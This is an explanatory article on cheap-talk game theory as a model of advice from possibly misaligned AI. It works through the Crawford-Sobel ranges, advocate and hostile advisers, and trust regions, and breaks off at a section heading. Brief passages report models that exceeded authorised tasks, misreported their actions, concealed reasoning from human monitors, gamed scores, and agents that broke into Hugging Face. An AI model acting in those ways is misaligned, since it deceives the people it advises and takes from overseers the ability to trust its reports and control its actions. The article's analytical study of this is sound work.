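# Cheap talk and strategic communication models of advice from a possibly misaligned AI

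## What is a sender-receiver game, and how does it describe advice from an AI?

A sender-receiver game is a model of advice. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The sender observes a fact and sends a message about it. The receiver reads the message and takes an action that matters to both. Economists have used these games to study hiring, bargaining and politics, where the better-informed person often has a stake in what the listener does.

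Advice from an AI system has the same structure. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks in which a language model has access to material that its user does not see, such as summarising a résumé, explaining a legal clause, or recommending a next step from a private database. The user often cannot verify the answer and does not know what the system tends to bring about as a result of its training. For example, a shop may have tuned its assistant to sell, or a platform may have tuned a recommender to hold attention. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) therefore treats algorithmic advice as a problem of strategic communication as well as prediction. A thermometer's past accuracy is a good guide to its next reading because the reading does not depend on what anyone will do with it. If an adviser's message depends on the action it will produce,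 its accuracy on questions where it has no stake may be a poor guide to its accuracy on questions where it does.

### The parts of the game

The *state* is the fact that the receiver needs to know. The sender observes all or part of it, while the receiver starts with only a probability for each possibility. A *payoff* is a number that shows how an outcome ranks for one of the parties. When the sender is an AI system, its payoffs summarise which outcomes its messages tend to promote, and need not represent wishes or feelings.

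In *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) writes the sender's payoff as u_S(a, θ) and the receiver's as u_R(a, θ), where θ is the state and a is the receiver's action. This is a game of *cheap talk* because neither payoff depends directly on the message, which is also non-binding and which the receiver cannot verify. Messages can still change both payoffs because people respond to them, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*.

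After receiving a message, the receiver updates her belief about the state using *Bayes' rule*. She multiplies her starting probability for each state by the chance that the sender would send this message in that state, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own. In each state, the sender picks a message that leads to the action it likes best among those it can induce. The receiver picks the best action given her belief, and her belief after any message in use follows from Bayes' rule applied to the sender's actual strategy. She doesn't know the state, but she knows the sender's strategy, so the sender cannot mislead her on average.

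### The proposal example

Suppose a user must decide whether to adopt a proposal, such as a contract that an AI system has read and she has not. The proposal is good with probability 0.3. Her payoff is +1 if she adopts a good proposal, −1 if she adopts a bad one, and 0 if she declines. Without advice, her expected payoff from adopting is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, so she declines. More generally, if she thinks the proposal is good with probability p, her expected payoff from adopting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p exceeds one half.

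An adviser that sees whether the contract is good and always reports it truthfully would raise her average payoff from 0 to 0.3. She would adopt in the 30 per cent of cases where the report is favourable, gaining 1 each time, and decline otherwise. No advice could do better, because she would make the right choice in every state.

Honest advice can also be useless to her. A message is *informative* if it changes the receiver's beliefs, and *useful* if acting on it raises her expected payoff. Suppose the adviser is honest but fallible, and judges both good and bad contracts correctly 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a favourable report raises her belief that the contract is good from 0.3 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39. She still declines, so her payoff is the same as if she had not read the report. At 80 per cent accuracy, a favourable report raises her belief to about 0.63,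 she adopts, and her average payoff becomes 0.1. The break-even accuracy is 70 per cent.

The receiver's belief may stay at 0.3 even if the adviser knows the state and shares her aims, because every cheap-talk game also has a *babbling* equilibrium. *Signaling Games* (2007), an encyclopedia article, defines this as an equilibrium in which the sender's strategy does not depend on what it knows and the receiver's does not depend on what she hears. If the receiver ignores messages, every message brings the sender the same result, so it loses nothing by sending messages unrelated to the state. If the messages are unrelated to the state, Bayes' rule leaves her belief at its starting value of 0.3 whatever she reads, so she loses nothing by ignoring them. This reasoning doesn't depend on the sender's aims, so it holds even when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing.

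Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd in that case, at least between parties who share a language. Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. She and the employer both want her in the job that suits her ability. The definition of an equilibrium allows Sally to say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, if the employer understands the code. It also allows the employer to treat everything she says as noise. But real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. So a babbling equilibrium is a reason to expect advice to fail only when the sender's aims rule out a more informative one. Farrell and Rabin show this by changing the example so that the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it whatever her ability. Her claim to high ability then conveys nothing, since a low-ability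 Sally would make the same claim.

### Advisers that want something else

In these games, an adviser is *misaligned* when, in at least some states, it does better if the receiver takes an action that is worse for her. The word does not imply malice. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, uses alignment more broadly, to mean getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He separates goal alignment, roughly whether the system tries to accomplish the goal set for it, from value alignment, whether it holds to a set of principles when its objectives are unclear or in conflict. A sales assistant that pursues the goal the shop set for it can still be misaligned with the customer it advises.

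Sally in the changed story is an *advocate*, a misaligned adviser that wants the same action in every state. In the proposal example, the advocate wants adoption, so it writes "the proposal is good" whether the contract is good or bad. If the receiver knows that she faces an advocate, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3 that the proposal is good. This is the same as her prior, so she declines.

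Giving the advocate more messages to choose from would not help it. If one message led to adoption more often than another, the advocate would send the more successful one in both states, so in equilibrium every message it uses must be equally likely to lead to adoption. The receiver's beliefs after the various messages must average 0.3, so at least one message must leave her belief below one half, where she declines. She must therefore decline after every message. The advocate, now indifferent between messages, might still reveal something that moves her belief to 0.2 or 0.4, but this information would be useless to her because she declines at both. The advocate also does worse than a truthful adviser, which would get adoption 30 per cent of the time.

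A *hostile adviser* tries to minimize the receiver's payoff. It wants her to adopt bad proposals and decline good ones, so the action it wants depends on the state. If she knew it always reported the opposite of the truth, she could reverse its reports and earn the full 0.3, but the adviser would then have reason to stop lying. Wolitzky notes that when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling.

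A known advocate and a known hostile adviser are thus equally worthless. They differ in the harm they do to a receiver who takes them at their word:

| Adviser | Action it wants if the proposal is good | Action it wants if the proposal is bad | Average payoff to a receiver who believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Adopt | Decline | 0.3 |
| Advocate | Adopt | Adopt | −0.4 |
| Hostile | Decline | Adopt | −0.7 |

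Modelling an adviser with a small *bias* requires a question whose answer is a matter of degree, such as how much money to set aside for a repair. The state is the best amount for the receiver, and the adviser wants the receiver to set aside that amount plus a fixed amount b. The adviser would like to exaggerate, but only up to a point, because an amount far too high is bad for the adviser as well. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case in 1982, in the paper that founded the field, and found that such an adviser can still convey rough information if b is not too large.

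A receiver who cannot tell whether her adviser is aligned can only assign a probability that it is, called the *alignment probability* and written α. Even developers cannot set α at one. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Two months later Axios cited more than two dozen sources as saying that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations for human monitors, according to a summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives results from the security company Gray Swan in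 which the rate of gaming a score instead of doing the task varied widely between systems, from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Why AI advice is closest to cheap talk

Other economic models of communication each drop one feature of cheap talk. In costly signalling, the sender reveals what it knows by spending money or effort, for example on years of education, in a way that a sender with worse news would not find worthwhile. With verifiable evidence, the state determines which messages the sender can send, so a sender with bad news cannot produce a document that exists only when the news is good. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender has *commitment*, which means that before the state is known, it binds itself to a rule for what to report in each state, and the receiver knows the rule.

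A chat assistant's verdict on a contract has none of these features. The assistant can write "this contract is sound" with the same effort whether the sentence is true or false. Hasani Balyani and colleagues choose cheap talk over Bayesian persuasion because a language model answers after seeing the input and cannot commit to a reporting policy that outsiders have verified. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) argues more generally that in many settings it is unreasonable to assume the sender can credibly commit.

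In the theory, commitment matters only because the receiver knows the sender's rule and can rely on it. A deployed model is in a sense committed, because its weights (the numbers that determine its output) do not usually change between questions, so what it will say about every contract is fixed before it sees any. But the user does not know the rule in the weights, and by Pachocki's account, no description that the developers can fully understand captures the system's overall behaviour. The developer may also replace the model next month. A published statement of how the model ought to behave is useful evidence of what the developer was aiming for, but it does not guarantee that the model will behave that way.

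The cheap-talk model fits AI advice imperfectly in two other ways. A user can run a program against her own tests or put a proof through a proof checker, and to that extent she has verifiable evidence, but the system's assurance that the tests cover the case she cares about is still cheap talk. Training may also have made the system avoid false statements even where they would serve its other aims. The sender's payoff would then depend on the message itself, contrary to the cheap-talk assumption. Wolitzky describes a version of the small-bias model with such a penalty for lying. In the standard case, even a vanishingly small penalty selects the most informative equilibrium, provided that higher states never produce lower messages and higher messages never produce lower actions. Experiments would be needed to find out how much weight trained systems give to honesty.

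### What the comparison assumes

A sender in these games has one payoff function, which applies to every question. Trained systems may not be so consistent. Pachocki sees the central difficulty of alignment as generalization: a system can fail to apply the values reinforced in training to situations unlike those it trained on. He cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. The agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what training had taught them elsewhere. Such a system could resemble an aligned adviser on one question and a misaligned one on the next. The receiver can allow for this by keeping a separate α for each kind of question, but then good advice on one kind tells her less about advice on another. She also can't determine α from a developer's tests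 alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use of a long-running model that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

The receiver in the model reasons by Bayes' rule and knows how each kind of adviser would talk. Real people are more trusting. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than the theory implies they should. Trust does no harm when the adviser is truthful, but in the proposal example a user who trusts an advocate loses 0.4 on average, a loss the Bayesian receiver avoids by declining. Advice that the theory classes as worthless to a careful receiver may therefore leave a credulous one worse off than having no adviser.

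Equilibrium analysis also assumes that both sides have reached an equilibrium, which learning does not guarantee. *The Algorithmic Advantage* analyses cheap talk by a sender that learns through reinforcement, adjusting its messages according to the rewards they bring. It proves that no stable language emerges when the sender's and receiver's preferences are misaligned. For a system still in training, it is safer to treat an equilibrium as a benchmark for what advice could convey than as a forecast of what the system will say.

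## When does advice from an adviser with a known bias carry no information?

A customer who knows that a shop's assistant always recommends spending $1,200 too much can subtract $1,200. But if customers do this, the assistant would do better by adding $2,400, customers who expected that would subtract $2,400, and so on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the truth. As the bias grows, the ranges become fewer, until a single range covers every possibility and the report conveys no information.

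### From exaggeration to ranges

Suppose a receiver must decide how much money to set aside for a repair. The best amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $10,000. If she sets aside a, her loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The adviser's loss is (a − θ − b)², and the receiver knows its bias b. Because her loss is squared, her best response to any message is to set aside the average value of θ given that message.

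If the decision-maker took every report at face value, an adviser with b = 0.12 that saw θ = 0.5 would report 0.62, so exact truthfulness is not an equilibrium. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) restates Crawford and Sobel's conclusion that full revelation in this game requires b = 0.

That conclusion depends on the adviser being able to exaggerate by a small amount. Wolitzky gives a version in which the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, an adviser that sees 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the receiver's action then lands 1/16 from the adviser's ideal instead of 3/16. But if the bias is below 1/8, claiming the next state up would move the action further from the adviser's ideal than telling the truth would, so complete honesty is an equilibrium. Similarly, an adviser that would like a repair budget to be $1,000 too high has no reason to call a $2,500 job a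 $5,000 one if those are the only two possibilities.

Suppose θ can take any value, and one message leads the receiver to choose a low amount and another a high amount. The adviser prefers whichever amount is closer to θ + b, so it sends the "low" message for every θ below some boundary and the "high" message for every θ above it. Each message stands for an interval of θ values, or *cell*. At the boundary the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, because if it strictly preferred one there, it would also prefer that message just across the boundary.

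Let s, t and u be the ends of two neighbouring cells, with t the boundary between them. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its cell, so she sets aside (s + t)/2 or (t + u)/2. For the adviser to be indifferent at t, its ideal amount, t + b, must lie halfway between the two:

t + b = ½ × [(s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2]

This rearranges to u − t = (t − s) + 4b, so each cell is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N cells and the lowest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, an equilibrium with N cells exists only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Two cells require 4b < 1, so once b reaches 1/4, babbling is the only equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel proved the interval result for a wider class of preferences. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in the original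 proof, and the theorem still holds.

### What a given bias leaves

With b = 0.12, there can be at most two cells, because three would require 2 × 0.12 × 3 × 2 = 1.44 to be less than 1. The two cells have lengths ℓ and ℓ + 0.48, which sum to 1, so ℓ = 0.26. The adviser in effect says either "below $2,600" or "above $2,600", and the receiver sets aside $1,300 or $6,300 in response. If the best amount is exactly $2,600, the adviser would like her to set aside $3,800, which is $2,500 away from each of those two amounts.

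The receiver's average loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the cells, because θ falls in a cell of length ℓ with probability ℓ and has variance ℓ²/12 within it. Here it comes to (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. Babbling would cost her 1/12, about 0.083, and full revelation would cost her nothing. The same formulas give the most informative equilibrium at other biases:

| Bias b | Number of cells | Boundaries between cells | Receiver's average loss |
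|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

In *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), the best equilibrium falls to N cells when the bias b reaches 1/(2N(N + 1)). The third cell disappears at a bias of 1/12 and the second at 1/4, which leaves one cell, so the advice carries no information.

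The low cells are shorter, so the adviser is more precise when its report goes against its own interest. With b = 0.2, the message "below $1,000" is quite informative, while "above $1,000" adds little to what the receiver already knew.

The adviser also suffers from its lack of credibility. Its average loss is always the receiver's loss plus b², so at b = 0.12 it loses about 0.050 in equilibrium and would lose only 0.014 if she knew the truth. Before seeing θ, it would prefer to be an adviser that always tells the truth and that she believes. (She would do better too if she could bind herself to let the adviser choose the amount, since she would then lose only b².)

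Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, interprets b as the misalignment between the reward functions of two AI systems, the scores each is trained to raise. On this reading, the number of distinct messages a system can send doesn't matter. With a thousand available, it would still convey only two cells at b = 0.1. Similarly, a user who asks a biased adviser for a longer answer or another decimal place gets no more information if the extra detail is as uncheckable as the original claim.

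### Opposed interests and yes-or-no choices

When the adviser's gain is always the receiver's loss, as with a known hostile adviser, no message is useful, however many states and actions there are. By ignoring the adviser, the receiver can guarantee herself the payoff she would get without advice. The adviser can keep her from getting more by choosing messages at random, whatever the state, since she can then do no better than act on her prior. Wolitzky points out that the result requires exactly opposed payoffs. Two parties who merely rank the actions in opposite order may still agree about some gambles between actions, which can make a message useful.

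As the proposal example showed, an advocate has no useful message to send when the receiver faces a yes-or-no choice. Adding options does not help if they all lie on one scale and the receiver has a single best response to each belief. If a repair firm's assistant wants the customer to set aside as much as possible, and two messages lead to different amounts, it will always send the one that leads to the higher amount.

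### What an advocate can still compare

The advocate can be more credible when it knows about more than one thing. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) studied advisers whose payoff depends on what the receiver believes, regardless of the truth. They found that such an adviser can always make some credible comparison if the state has at least two dimensions.

Wolitzky illustrates this with a salesperson who has two products to sell to a buyer who wants at most one. The salesperson earns the same from either. The value to the buyer of each product, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only she knows the value of buying nothing. Without advice, she expects a value of 1/2 from either product and buys half the time. If the salesperson says which product is better, she expects a value of 2/3 from it and buys two thirds of the time.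 Her average payoff rises from 0.625 to 0.722, compared with 0.75 if she knew both products' values. The salesperson has no reason to lie, because praising one product lowers the buyer's expected value for the other to 1/3, and naming the worse product would bring a sale exactly as often.

Equal commissions simplify this example, but Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result also holds for unequal ones. The two qualities can be plotted as a point in a square, and the adviser reports which side of a straight line through the centre the point is on. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides, so the adviser then prefers the opposite report. Its preference changes smoothly as the line turns, so at some angle in between it is indifferent and has no reason to lie. If it gains more from good news about A than from good news about B, then at that angle the report favouring A raises the buyer's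 opinion of A only slightly, while the report favouring B raises her opinion of B a lot.

When the adviser's payoff is a weighted sum of the receiver's estimates, Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the comparisons can become almost arbitrarily fine. An adviser that wants fifty products to look good, and cares equally about each, could reveal nearly everything about how they compare without changing the buyer's estimate of their total quality. A shopping assistant tuned to sell may thus help a buyer choose among products, but in such an equilibrium it never effectively advises the buyer to buy none of them.

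Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, extended the analysis beyond these multidimensional cases. Their main observation is that an adviser whose preferences don't depend on the state gains credibility by degrading the information that serves it. Barton (2022) illustrates this with an example in *Robust Communication*. Exactly one of two products, A and B, is good, and the buyer thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. She buys a product only if she is at least three quarters sure it is good, as she would if a good purchase were worth 1 to her and a bad one −3. Otherwise, she walks away. The salesperson earns 1 from selling B and 1/2 from selling A, regardless of which is good.

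If the buyer fully trusted a recommendation of B, the salesperson would always give it. In equilibrium, the salesperson recommends B whenever B is good, and also one third of the time when A is good. A buyer who hears "A" is certain that A is good and buys it. A buyer who hears "B" is three quarters sure that B is good, since 0.5/(0.5 + 0.167) = 0.75. She is therefore indifferent between buying and not buying, and buys half the time. Both recommendations then earn the salesperson 1/2 on average, so it has no reason to change how it recommends. With the payoffs in brackets, the buyer gains 1/3 on average, compared with 0 without advice and 1 with a truthful adviser.

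An earlier draft, *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018), gives the general result. An adviser can reach a payoff above what it would get by staying silent if some way of reporting would earn it at least that much after every message. If some messages would earn more, it makes them less informative until all messages earn the same. Here honest reporting would earn the salesperson at least 1/2 whichever product is good, so it can reach 1/2 by making "B" less reliable. The advocate in the proposal example has no such way of reporting, because however it reports, some message must leave the receiver unwilling to adopt.

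### The objection from exact indifference

These equilibria require the adviser's message to depend on a fact that makes no difference to the adviser. The salesperson tells the truth about A two thirds of the time only because lying earns exactly the same amount. Suppose the salesperson also has a private reason, worth a few cents and unrelated to which product is good, to prefer selling one product this week. That preference will then determine the message, which will reveal nothing about which product is good.

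Barton proves that this problem is general in games with finitely many states and actions. If the adviser has private preferences, however small, that vary continuously and independently of the state, no equilibrium in which the adviser changes the receiver's decision survives. He credits Diehl and Kuzmics (2021) with an earlier proof for Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh had already shown that comparisons remain credible under some uncertainty about the adviser's preferences. This holds if the adviser has fewer possible sets of preferences than dimensions it knows about, or if one set is much more likely than any other. Barton's result is compatible with this because the adviser's private preferences in his model can take any value in a range. The continuous case seems more realistic for a trained system, because training could easily leave it with slight leanings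 towards one brand or style of answer, and nobody could list them all in advance.

But the objection also assumes that the adviser is completely indifferent to the truth, and Barton shows that a small departure from that assumption can restore communication. If the salesperson has a little sympathy for the buyer, they strictly prefer to recommend B when B is good. As long as this sympathy outweighs their private whims, the whims determine only how often they recommend B when A is good, and the equilibrium survives almost unchanged. Sympathy doesn't always help, though. In Barton's counterexample, an insurance broker sells several levels of cover, each including the one below, and a slight concern for the customer can destroy the persuasive equilibrium that a wholly indifferent broker could sustain.

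Comparative advice from a sales assistant is therefore less secure than the original results suggest. It probably carries information only if the assistant gives the user's interests at least a small weight, and whether that is enough depends on the kind of choice she faces.

### When the receiver cannot work out what follows from the advice

In the repair game, the receiver needs a single number. If she learned exactly how much the adviser wanted her to set aside, she could subtract the bias, b, and take her own best action. A patient who learns which treatment her doctor would most like to give can't make a similar correction. Even if she knows the doctor leans towards surgery, she doesn't know which other treatment would suit her better.

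*Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) models this difference. Each action leads to a numerical outcome. The receiver wants the outcome to be 0 and the expert wants it to be b. Doing nothing leads to a known outcome above b, so both want to lower it. Larger actions tend to lower the outcome, but not reliably, because outcomes follow a *Brownian motion*, a continuous path that moves randomly around an average slope. The expert knows the whole path. The receiver knows only its starting point, its negative average slope μ and its variance σ² per unit of action.

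The expert recommends the smallest action that leads to outcome b. The receiver knows this, so she expects the recommendation to give her b instead of the 0 she wants. She also knows that every smaller action leads to an outcome above b, since otherwise the expert would have recommended a smaller action. She could therefore do better only by choosing a larger action than the expert recommended. Increasing the action by x lowers the expected outcome by |μ|x but adds variance σ²x, so her expected loss is (b − |μ|x)² + σ²x. If σ² is at least 2b|μ|, this exceeds b², her loss from following the recommendation, for every positive x, so she follows it.

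For example, suppose the average slope is −1, the variance is 1 and b = 0.3. Following the advice gives her a loss of 0.09, while going 0.1 further gives her an expected loss of 0.2² + 0.1 = 0.14. She is certain that a better action exists beyond the recommendation, but she doesn't know where it is, and searching for it would increase her expected loss.

The expert thus gets exactly the outcome it would have chosen with full control of the decision. It can also name its favourite action precisely, because in the complex environment the receiver can't work out her own best action from it. In the repair game, the adviser must keep its reports vague because the receiver would use a precise one to take her own best action instead of the adviser's.

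If b exceeds σ²/(2|μ|) and there is no limit to how far the receiver can go, this equilibrium breaks down. She would go further than the expert recommends. The expert would expect this and adjust its recommendation to compensate, and the reports would lose their precision as they do in the repair game. Aybas and Callander show that the expert can keep control even with a larger bias if the range of actions is short enough. On a short range, the path may never get down to b. The expert then recommends the action with the lowest outcome available, which is also the best action for the receiver. She can't tell whether she is in this situation, where going further can only hurt her, or in the one where the recommendation gives exactly b. If the former is likely enough, she follows the recommendation. For any b below the outcome of doing nothing, this equilibrium exists if the range is short enough.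 Once b reaches that outcome, it disappears for every range, because the expert's and receiver's interests relative to doing nothing are then directly opposed.

A user who asks a much more knowledgeable AI system for a plan may be in the patient's position. She may understand the plan and know that the system's aims differ from hers, yet not know what a better plan would be. It is then rational for her to follow the advice, which leaves her better off than acting alone. But wherever their aims differ, she gets the outcome the system prefers. Misalignment harms her in this setting because she doesn't know the alternatives, not because the advice is uninformative.

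In the model, she knows b and how uncertain the alternatives are, but a real user might not. If she believed that b was small when it actually exceeded the outcome of doing nothing, she would follow recommendations that left her worse off than if she had never asked.

### Why theory does not select the informative equilibrium

Aybas and Callander describe the best equilibrium for the expert, and the table of biases above gives the most informative equilibrium in the repair game, but other equilibria exist in both cases. Whenever the repair game has an equilibrium with N cells, it also has one with every smaller number of cells. At b = 0.05 there are equilibria with one, two and three cells, in which the receiver's average loss is 0.083, 0.023 and 0.016. The adviser's average loss is higher than hers by b² in each, so before the adviser sees θ, both prefer three cells. Neither can switch to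 the three-cell equilibrium alone, for the same reason that neither can end babbling alone.

Crawford and Sobel argued informally that the parties would settle on the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky sets out a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) that a receiver should believe an adviser known to exaggerate when it says the amount is the lowest possible. Suppose b = 0.12 and the adviser sees θ = 0, so it wants her to set aside 0.12. In the babbling equilibrium she sets aside 0.5 whatever she reads, so the adviser would rather admit the truth and have her set aside 0. In the two-cell equilibrium she sets aside 0.13 after the "low" message, so the adviser has no reason to admit that θ = 0. In the repair game, only the equilibrium with the most cells leaves the adviser with no reason to make this admission. But the argument assumes that the receiver would believe the admission,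 and in the babbling equilibrium she ignores every message.

Stronger versions of the same idea rule out too many equilibria. Joseph Farrell proposed accepting an equilibrium only if the adviser could not gain by making a new, believable statement in plain language. Aybas and Callander note that no equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game meets this requirement, although their own expert's equilibrium does. Barton's two-product example has an equilibrium for every salesperson payoff between 0 and 1/2.

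In larger games it may be impractical even to find out whether a useful equilibrium exists. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* proves that this question is NP-hard when there are many states and actions, so there is probably no fast general method for answering it.

AI systems that learn to communicate by training together may end up ignoring their channel. Garrido-Merchán argues that this means training has reached the babbling equilibrium, not that it has malfunctioned. A bigger channel will not help, and the systems instead need something that favours a different equilibrium. Even two successful training runs may produce incompatible codes, because "low" and "high" work equally well with their meanings swapped.

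Hasani Balyani and colleagues test language models on the repair game, using the equilibrium with the most cells as an upper bound on how much a biased adviser can reveal in equilibrium. A model that distinguishes more cells exceeds that bound, while one that distinguishes fewer may be playing a less informative equilibrium or communicating badly.

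## How far should advice be followed when the adviser may be aligned or hostile?

In the proposal example, an adviser known to be aligned is worth 0.3 to the receiver, and a known advocate is worth nothing. If the adviser could be either, the value of its advice depends on the probability α that it is aligned.

### If the misaligned adviser is an advocate

Suppose the adviser is aligned with probability α and is otherwise an advocate. The receiver then reads "adopt" whenever the contract is good, and also when it is bad and the adviser is an advocate. By Bayes' rule, her belief that the contract is good after reading "adopt" is

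0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − α))

Her belief after a recommendation exceeds one half only if α is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. At α = 0.5, the recommendation raises her belief from 0.3 to 0.46, but she still declines, so the information has no value to her. At α = 0.8, her belief rises to 0.68, she adopts, and her average payoff is 0.16.

Only an aligned adviser says "decline", so that message proves the contract is bad even if α is 0.01. The warning doesn't help the receiver here because she would have declined anyway. But if 60 per cent of proposals were good, she would adopt without advice and earn 0.2 on average, and a warning would change her decision. Her average payoff with the adviser would be 0.2 + 0.4α, so she would gain from any positive α, even if she mostly distrusted the adviser. The 4/7 threshold therefore applies to a receiver who would decline without advice.

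Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found a similar asymmetry in an early model of uncertain bias, where investors don't know whether a financial analyst's incentives match their own. Any such doubt makes full revelation impossible. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose incentives do match can credibly convey bad news, but never good news. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, explains that an unbiased analyst can be precise only with messages that an analyst with an upward bias would never use. If the adviser on the repair budget might have a bias of $1,200, an aligned adviser could not be precise about amounts above $1,200.

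Blanes i Vidal also used a large database of earnings forecasts to test a related model, in which the analyst is either honest or biased upwards. When an average analyst forecast earnings 10 cents above the consensus, actual earnings were on average only 2 cents above it. When the forecast was 10 cents below, earnings were on average 13 cents below. The share price rose by 0.15 per cent on the higher forecasts and fell by 0.7 per cent on the lower ones. Investors seem to have allowed for at least the direction of the bias. In the model, beyond a certain point, a more optimistic forecast has no further effect on investors.

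### If the misaligned adviser is hostile

A receiver who follows the advice earns 0.3 on average if the adviser is aligned and loses 0.7 if it is hostile. If the adviser is aligned with probability α, her average payoff is 0.3α − 0.7(1 − α), or α − 0.7, so she should follow the advice only if α exceeds 0.7.

| α | Belief after "adopt" (advocate) | Payoff from following (advocate) | Belief after "adopt" (hostile) | Payoff from following (hostile) |
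|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

The advocate requires less trust than the hostile adviser because it is right, by accident, about every good contract, while the hostile adviser is always wrong. For the receiver, an adviser that is aligned with probability α and otherwise always lies is equivalent to an honest adviser that judges contracts correctly with probability α. This is why the break-even accuracy for the honest but fallible adviser was also 0.7.

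She may also be unsure which of the three kinds of adviser she faces. If the adviser is aligned with probability α, an advocate with probability β and hostile with probability γ, her expected gain from following the advice is 0.3α − 0.4β − 0.7γ. With probabilities of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, this is 0.04, so she should follow the advice even though α is below 0.7.

### The trust region

To use that formula, the receiver must know what misaligned advisers want and how common each kind is. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, look for a rule that protects her without this knowledge. Their model has N possible states, and the adviser's report gives a probability for each. With probability α, the adviser reports its true belief. Otherwise it can send any report it likes. The receiver, who may have some information of her own, chooses a rule for how to act after each report, and she ranks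 rules by

α × (her average payoff if every report is truthful) + (1 − α) × (her average payoff if every report is the most harmful one available)

The second term assumes that the misaligned adviser is hostile, meaning that it knows her rule and uses everything it knows to hurt her. No other kind of misalignment could give her a lower average payoff.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to choosing a *trust region*, which is a set of beliefs. If the adviser reports a belief inside the region, the receiver acts as if it were her own. If the reported belief is outside, she acts on the nearest belief on the region's boundary instead. The distance between two beliefs is what she would lose on average by acting on one when the other is correct, which is a Bregman distance.

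The decision-maker does best to answer each report, even one she doesn't trust, with whichever of the responses she is willing to make would be best if the report were true. A hostile adviser can send any report, so the harm it can do depends only on which responses she is willing to make, not on which report triggers each one. Ignoring extreme reports while still responding to moderate ones would therefore give her no extra protection, and it would waste information when the adviser is aligned.

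A larger region raises her payoff when the adviser is aligned and lowers it when the adviser is hostile. At α = 1 the region can contain every belief, and at α = 0 it contains only her starting belief, so she ignores the adviser.

The model assumes that an aligned adviser reports truthfully. Under this rule it has no reason to do otherwise, because a true report already gets the best response the receiver is willing to make. In other settings, an aligned adviser may do better by shading its advice. *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) describes a receiver who can take action 1, 2 or 3 and initially favours 1. The adviser is either aligned or always recommends 3. A wary receiver accepts a recommendation of 2 but rejects 3 and stays with 1. An aligned adviser who knows that 3 is best should then recommend 2, since this gets her closer to the right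 action.

In Ballyk's laboratory experiment, where people played the aligned adviser, 63 per cent told the full truth in the first round and only 21 per cent gave the best recommendation. After twenty rounds, 45 per cent gave the best recommendation. Advisers would not have to work out which recommendation was best if the receiver could adjust the advice, for example by choosing 2 when told "3". An AI system trained never to shade the truth would be more useful to such a receiver than to one who can only accept or reject its advice.

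### How the region works with two states

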